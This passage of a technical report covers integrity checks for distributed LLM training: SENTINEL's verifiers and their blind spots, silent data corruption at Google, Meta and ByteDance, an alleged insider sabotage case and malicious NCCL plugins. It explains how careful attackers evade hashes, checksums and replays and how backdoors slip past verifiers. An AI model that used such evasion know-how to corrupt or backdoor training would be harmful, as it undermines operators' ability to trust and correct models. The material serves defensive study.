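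The limits come from recent honest behaviour. Suppose the middle half of past distances lies between 1.8 and 2.2, with a median of 2.0. The usual rule allows 1.5 times the width of that range on either side of the median, so the verifier flags any distance of 1.4 or less, or of 2.6 or more. It adjusts the factor of 1.5 during training to keep false alarms rare.

A worker whose distance is more than 100 times the limit is banned immediately, and five smaller violations also lead to a ban. One violation expires after 100 clean steps, so an honest worker can recover from an occasional unusual batch. A false activation can make honest workers in later stages look suspicious, so the verifier that detects it signals later verifiers to ignore that batch. The affected workers receive the stored average gradient instead of a corrupted one.

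### Which attacks slip past SENTINEL

The main tests used the Llama 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Without verification, sending old activations raised the final loss from 3.82 to 7.68, and sending only zeros raised it to 11.76. With SENTINEL, the loss stayed between 3.81 and 3.84 under all the activation attacks.

The detector still missed reversed or randomly changed signs in the activation gradients, probably because these gradients average close to zero over many batches. A reversed gradient then lies about as far from the moving average as the correct one.

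*SENTINEL* reports F1 scores consistently above 90%, but the scores in several of its harder tests were lower. In the table, precision is the share of banned workers that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that the system banned.

| Model and workers | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 128 workers | Mixture | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| 0.6 billion, 256 workers | Noise added to activations | 100% | 25.6% | 40.8% |
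| 1.2 billion, 64 workers | Activations from 100 steps earlier | 37.5% | 100% | 54.5% |
| 4 billion, 176 workers | Mixture, activations only | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% |

With the largest model, nearly a third of the attackers escaped, but the final loss was only 0.05 higher than in a clean run. In the 1.2-billion-parameter test, five of every eight banned workers were honest. Banning honest workers could drive volunteers away even if the model remains sound.

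### What SENTINEL assumes about the organiser

The verifiers must be honest, because everything that passes between stages goes through them, and a dishonest one could alter the values or ban honest workers. *SENTINEL* proposes running them on the organiser's own routing machines, which cost about $0.15 an hour compared with $1.21 for a GPU worker. But Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that the company's 13-billion-parameter run of September 2026 replaced these central machines with direct routing between participants. In such a system, SENTINEL's verifiers would have to run somewhere else.

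Training must also begin with honest workers only, so that the first averages and limits are sound. In the main tests, this phase lasted 1,000 of 5,000 steps. An organiser can do this by starting with its own machines and admitting the public later. It would also have to run the first and last stages, which handle the text and calculate the loss. In a model with 16 equal stages, those two account for an eighth of the workers.

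Another requirement is harder to guarantee: more than half of the workers at every stage must be honest. *SENTINEL* gives a formula for the number of malicious workers that random assignment can tolerate. With d workers at each of p stages, and at most a probability ε that some stage lacks an honest majority, that number is

d · p/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

For the main test's 16 stages of eight workers and ε = 1%, the result is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. If a quarter of the 128 workers were malicious and all workers were assigned to stages at random, the chance that at least one stage had no honest majority would be over 80%. The tests avoided this by placing exactly two malicious workers at each stage. With 100 workers per stage, the formula would allow about 31% of workers to be malicious.

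*SENTINEL* tested an attacker that knows the method, keeps its own moving average and pushes the values steadily in one direction. The verifiers caught every such attacker. But this attack would have ruined the model without verification, so the result is little evidence that they would catch an attack designed to leave ordinary performance intact. *SENTINEL* also proves that undetected attackers can move the end point of training only by an amount proportional to the detection limit. This bound concerns the ordinary loss, which a backdoor need not raise.

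*SENTINEL* does not cover backdoors, and Ersoy and colleagues did not test their backdoor against it. Their attacker held a middle stage, where SENTINEL allows strangers to work. The training text contained no trigger, so the verifiers would have seen only the small side effects of the changed parameters on ordinary text. A direct test would run that attack with SENTINEL switched on and measure how often the trigger still works.

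## What corruption has been found in real training clusters, and how is it caught?

Operators of large clusters have repeatedly found chips that compute wrong results without raising an error. They catch many of these faults by repeating calculations or comparing results that should be identical. The same checks can expose a careless saboteur, but not one who changes the program that every machine runs. The best-known allegation of sabotage inside a training cluster, at ByteDance in 2024, includes few technical details.

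### How often chips compute wrong results

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that raises no error. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that error-correcting codes protect a GPU's memory but not its arithmetic circuits.

Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023) that it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's count of these errors for its Llama 3 model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a later Meta job. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what a new detector found at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

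| Operator | Size of the training | Silent data corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | A large fleet of Google's own chips in several data centres | An event expected every week or two |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 GPUs for 54 days | 6 unplanned interruptions |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 GPUs | 37 interruptions, traced to 7 machines |
| ByteDance | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents on 13 GPUs |

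At ByteDance's rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident every

35,000,000 / (18 × 10,000) ≈ 194 hours

or about eight days, which is close to Google's estimate. Meta's 37 interruptions include runs that stopped because of undefined numbers, so they aren't directly comparable with the six for Llama 3. Counts of interruptions also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

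These faults can be very small and hard to trace. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Engineers found the faulty machine by working out which server held that part of the model. Such investigations took Meta between several hours and several days.

Testing new machines isn't enough, because many chips become faulty later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. About a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared around a year afterwards. Many GPUs failed only with certain calculations or ranges of numbers. When engineers repeated the work that had triggered an alarm, some GPUs made an error every time and others only once in 100 million attempts.

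An intermittent hardware fault is easy to mistake for a software bug or sabotage. When ByteDance engineers restarted a job ten times from the same saved state, the loss jumped in only some runs, and at different steps each time. A software bug would normally have appeared at the same step, so they began to suspect the hardware.

### How one faulty chip affects every worker

Suppose again that workers A, B and C should compute the gradients (1,2,3), (4,5,6) and (7,8,9), but B's faulty chip produces 4,000 instead of 4. The first entries then add up to 4,008 instead of 12, so all three workers receive an average of 1,336 instead of 4, as they would after deliberate tampering. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, point out that adding up the gradients also hides which machine made the error.

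A chip can also make an error after the all-reduce, while it updates its own copy of the model. At first only that copy is wrong, but the gradients that the chip then computes from it enter the average that all the chips use.

The network spreads these errors but seems to cause few of them. Lei and colleagues traced incidents to arithmetic circuits and memory, but found none that arose in communication. They suggest this is because the network links have error checks.

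### What faulty chips do to a language model

Ma and colleagues studied real faults rather than simulated ones, using 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. Every operation ran in a fixed order, so any difference between the two came from the hardware.

To measure the error in a single gradient, researchers copied parameters from a healthy machine to each faulty one after every step, so that errors couldn't build up. The largest error was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient on the worst machine and 0.8% on the median machine. Individual numbers inside the model were sometimes wrong by a factor of more than 100.

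Ma and colleagues then let the errors build up while they trained a model from scratch. The parameters drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machines, but the loss stayed almost the same, so an operator watching only the loss would have missed the corruption.

They also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one machine, though, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model's accuracy on one set of questions was 0% instead of 91%. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier, and those models recovered.

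Each of these models trained entirely on one faulty machine. In a data-parallel job with 1,000 similar workers, averaging would reduce a 5.1% error in one worker's gradient to about 0.005%. Averaging doesn't help against very large errors. At Poolside, which trains coding models on up to 6,144 GPUs, a single machine once drove the length of the combined gradient to about one million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs.

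### The sabotage allegation at ByteDance

ByteDance dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 and later sued the intern. According to TechNode, the company alleges that the intern tampered with a model-training project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. ByteDance says this disrupted a research project in its commercialisation technology team but didn't affect official projects or other business.

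Online posts claimed much greater damage, including losses of more than $10 million and disruption to thousands of GPUs. ByteDance publicly denied those claims in October 2024. The intern has repeatedly denied any involvement.

The company asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode reported the case before the hearing and didn't specify which code the intern allegedly changed, or whether the changes affected gradients or the synchronisation layer.

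The case is therefore weak evidence about attacks on all-reduce, but it illustrates the insider threat. An intern on a research team normally has a valid account and permission to run code, so firewalls, passwords and encrypted links, which could have kept out the Ray intruders, don't stop an intern.

### Malicious code inside the training process

Encrypted links can't protect a gradient that malicious code changes before the training program sends it. An attacker could hide such code in an NCCL plugin, which cloud providers and hardware makers use to choose between rings and trees, measure performance or carry network traffic. *NCCLbpf* (Zheng, 2026) explains that NCCL loads plugins into the training process, where they run with all of its privileges and no sandbox to limit what they can reach. A malicious plugin could therefore read the model or change gradients in memory. The paper doesn't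 report any such attack, but it describes plugin bugs that crashed training jobs.

NCCLbpf lets operators write their tuning rules as small programs in eBPF, a restricted format that Linux developers created to extend the operating system safely. Before a rule runs, a verifier checks that it will finish and that it uses only the memory it is allowed to. In Zheng's test, the verifier accepted seven safe programs and rejected seven unsafe ones. Each decision took 80 to 130 nanoseconds longer than with ordinary code, which is at most 0.03% of the time for a 128 MB all-reduce on eight GPUs.

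These rules can choose the algorithm, the protocol and the number of parallel channels, but they can't rewrite the gradients. However, a deliberately bad rule that allowed only one channel passed the verifier and reduced speed by 87% to 95%.

NCCLbpf also assumes that the cluster's operators write the rules and are honest. It doesn't stop an insider who can make NCCL load an ordinary plugin or change the training program. To stop such an insider, the operator has to control who can change the code and check which files each job loads.

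### What each check can catch

In the table, a careless attacker sends obviously wrong values from one machine, while a careful one makes small changes, behaves honestly when checked, and may have altered the program on every machine.

| Check | Random fault | Careless attacker | Careful attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss and gradient norm | Large errors only | Usually | No | Almost none |
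| Comparing hashes of model copies | If the copies differ | If the copies differ | No | Hashing at intervals; Poolside gives no figure |
| Checksums | Most errors in the calculations they cover | If the checksum no longer matches | No | About 1% to 3% |
| Repeating a step on other hardware | If the fault recurs or the original result is on record | On the same condition | Only with the original result and a clean program | Under 4%, plus the repeated steps |
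| Rolling back to a checkpoint | Undoes damage that another check has found | Same | Only if a clean checkpoint and a clean program exist | All work since that checkpoint |

### Watching the loss and gradient norm

Most operators already record the loss and the length of the gradient, so checking them adds almost no work. But these checks would have caught only 25% of the defective GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. When the researchers inserted errors on purpose, the two measures caught 16% to 17% of them, more than 100 steps late on average.

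*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) tests a method that looks for suspicious parameter updates and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. The method limited the damage from simulated faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

These measurements would reveal a false gradient a thousand times too long, but might not reveal a reversed gradient of normal length. The pipeline backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted hardly changed the loss.

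### Comparing copies of the model

Poolside periodically compares hashes of the parameters in all the model's copies. This catches an error that a chip makes while updating its own copy, but not the 4,000 in the earlier example, because it affects every copy equally.

The hashes also exposed software bugs. In one case, the program that saves the model left one worker with 64-bit settings while the others used 32-bit ones, so the copies of the model slowly diverged.

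A compromised worker can defeat the comparison by reporting the hash of the correct parameters while using different ones. The method also requires at least two complete copies of the parameters, but a fully sharded job may have only one, spread over all its machines.

### Checksums carried through a sum

A checksum lets workers check an addition without repeating it. Suppose each worker has three numbers and sends their sum as a fourth.

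| | Gradient | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 6 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 15 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 24 |
| Correct result of all-reduce | 12, 15, 18 | 45 |
| Result with an error in the first sum | −24, 15, 18 | 45 |

In the correct result, 12 + 15 + 18 = 45, which matches the checksum. In the last row, the numbers add up to 9 instead of 45, so the workers detect the error. An attacker can avoid detection by also subtracting 36 from the checksum. The check also misses an error that B's chip makes before it calculates its checksum. If B starts with 4,000, its checksum is 4,011, and the final numbers add up to 4,041, which matches the final checksum.

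Operators therefore also need to check the calculations that produce the gradient, most of which are matrix multiplications. For example, multiplying the row (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (5, 6) gives (13, 16), whose entries add up to 29. The GPU can get the same total by first adding the entries in each row of the matrix, which gives 7 and 11, and then calculating 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 = 29. If the two totals differ, one of the calculations is wrong.

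Rounding complicates this check because language models usually train with two-byte numbers, whose rounding errors can be larger than the fault. Ma and colleagues found such checksums unreliable for this reason. Lei and colleagues add up the results inside the GPU before it rounds them to two bytes. In their tests, this caught nearly all inserted errors that were about 10,000 times smaller than those the ordinary method could catch.

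AEGIS repeats a suspicious calculation while the GPU is waiting for other machines, and reports a fault only if the results differ. Many training programs also compute some values twice to save memory, and AEGIS compares the two results. This comparison exposed 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance. In production, AEGIS slowed training by only 0.86% because it calculated just a sample of the checksums. Calculating all of them slowed training by at most 2.6%.

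In a separate test, AEGIS detected faults on all eight machines, while the manufacturer's diagnostic program detected faults on two. The test puts the diagnostic program at a disadvantage because all eight machines had passed stress tests before they failed in training. In production, AEGIS missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a calculation that AEGIS doesn't cover.

Another option is to protect only the most vulnerable calculations. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats part of the attention calculation, which a language model uses to relate words to each other, because errors there had lasting effects. Together with two other safeguards, this slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

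### Repeating a step on other hardware

Google used to need many hours to find a faulty machine. Its system now immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each device, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

ByteDance's SDCHunter, described by Zheng and colleagues, also starts when something looks wrong. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data, and compares hashes of the values that pass between pipeline stages. If one group of machines produces hashes that differ from the rest, the job continues without that group, usually within an hour. Engineers then find the faulty GPU while training goes on.

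SDCHunter detected all the defective production GPUs in a comparison, while three kinds of stress test detected 20% to 37.5% of them. The comparison included only GPUs whose defects ByteDance had confirmed, so it excludes any that nobody caught. SDCHunter detected 91% of artificially inserted errors.

Like Verde, SDCHunter needs healthy machines to produce exactly the same numbers. NCCL can switch between rings and trees when network conditions change, which alters the order of additions and can change the results. ByteDance fixes the order for the whole run, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. The RepOps library is much slower, but it addresses the harder problem of making different GPU models produce the same numbers.

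Ma and colleagues suggest checking for corruption with an extra worker that repeats another worker's calculation at every step. In a job with 64 workers, this requires 1.6% more hardware and checks each worker once every 64 steps on average. A GPU that makes an error in one step out of 10,000 would go undetected for about 640,000 steps on average.

A dishonest worker can avoid being caught by a replay if it computes the correct gradient when the step is repeated. It then looks just like a chip with an intermittent fault. To detect that the gradient changed, the operator needs a hash of the one the worker originally sent, similar to the commitments that volunteers make in open runs.

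Repeating a training step on a second machine doesn't expose an insider who has changed the program, because the second machine runs the same changed program and gets the same result. To catch this, the operator would have to repeat the step with a separate copy of the approved code, on a machine the insider can't change.

### Rolling back to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and the optimiser's state. After removing a faulty machine, engineers can reload a checkpoint from before the error and repeat the lost steps. According to Wan, Liu and colleagues, checkpoints are commonly saved every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. ByteDance's system can save one after every step with less than 0.9% overhead.

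Late detection can make the newest checkpoints useless. In Zheng and colleagues' test with inserted errors, monitoring the loss took an average of 127 steps to detect an error. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, at least one would usually be corrupt by then. They estimate that a fault that appears only about once in 10,000 steps could corrupt ten or more checkpoints and force the operator to repeat about 1.5% of the run. SDCHunter therefore returns to the latest checkpoint that has passed its checks.

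Operators don't always need to return to an earlier checkpoint. After Poolside removed its faulty machine, training continued and recovered after a short period. Continuing this way is reasonable after a random error but riskier after sabotage, because later training may not remove a backdoor.

Sabotage also makes it harder to decide how far to go back. If a backdoor never changed the loss, the operator may not know when it entered the model, and every available checkpoint may contain it. If the attacker changed the training program, the operator has to restore the code as well as the parameters, or the program will insert the backdoor again.
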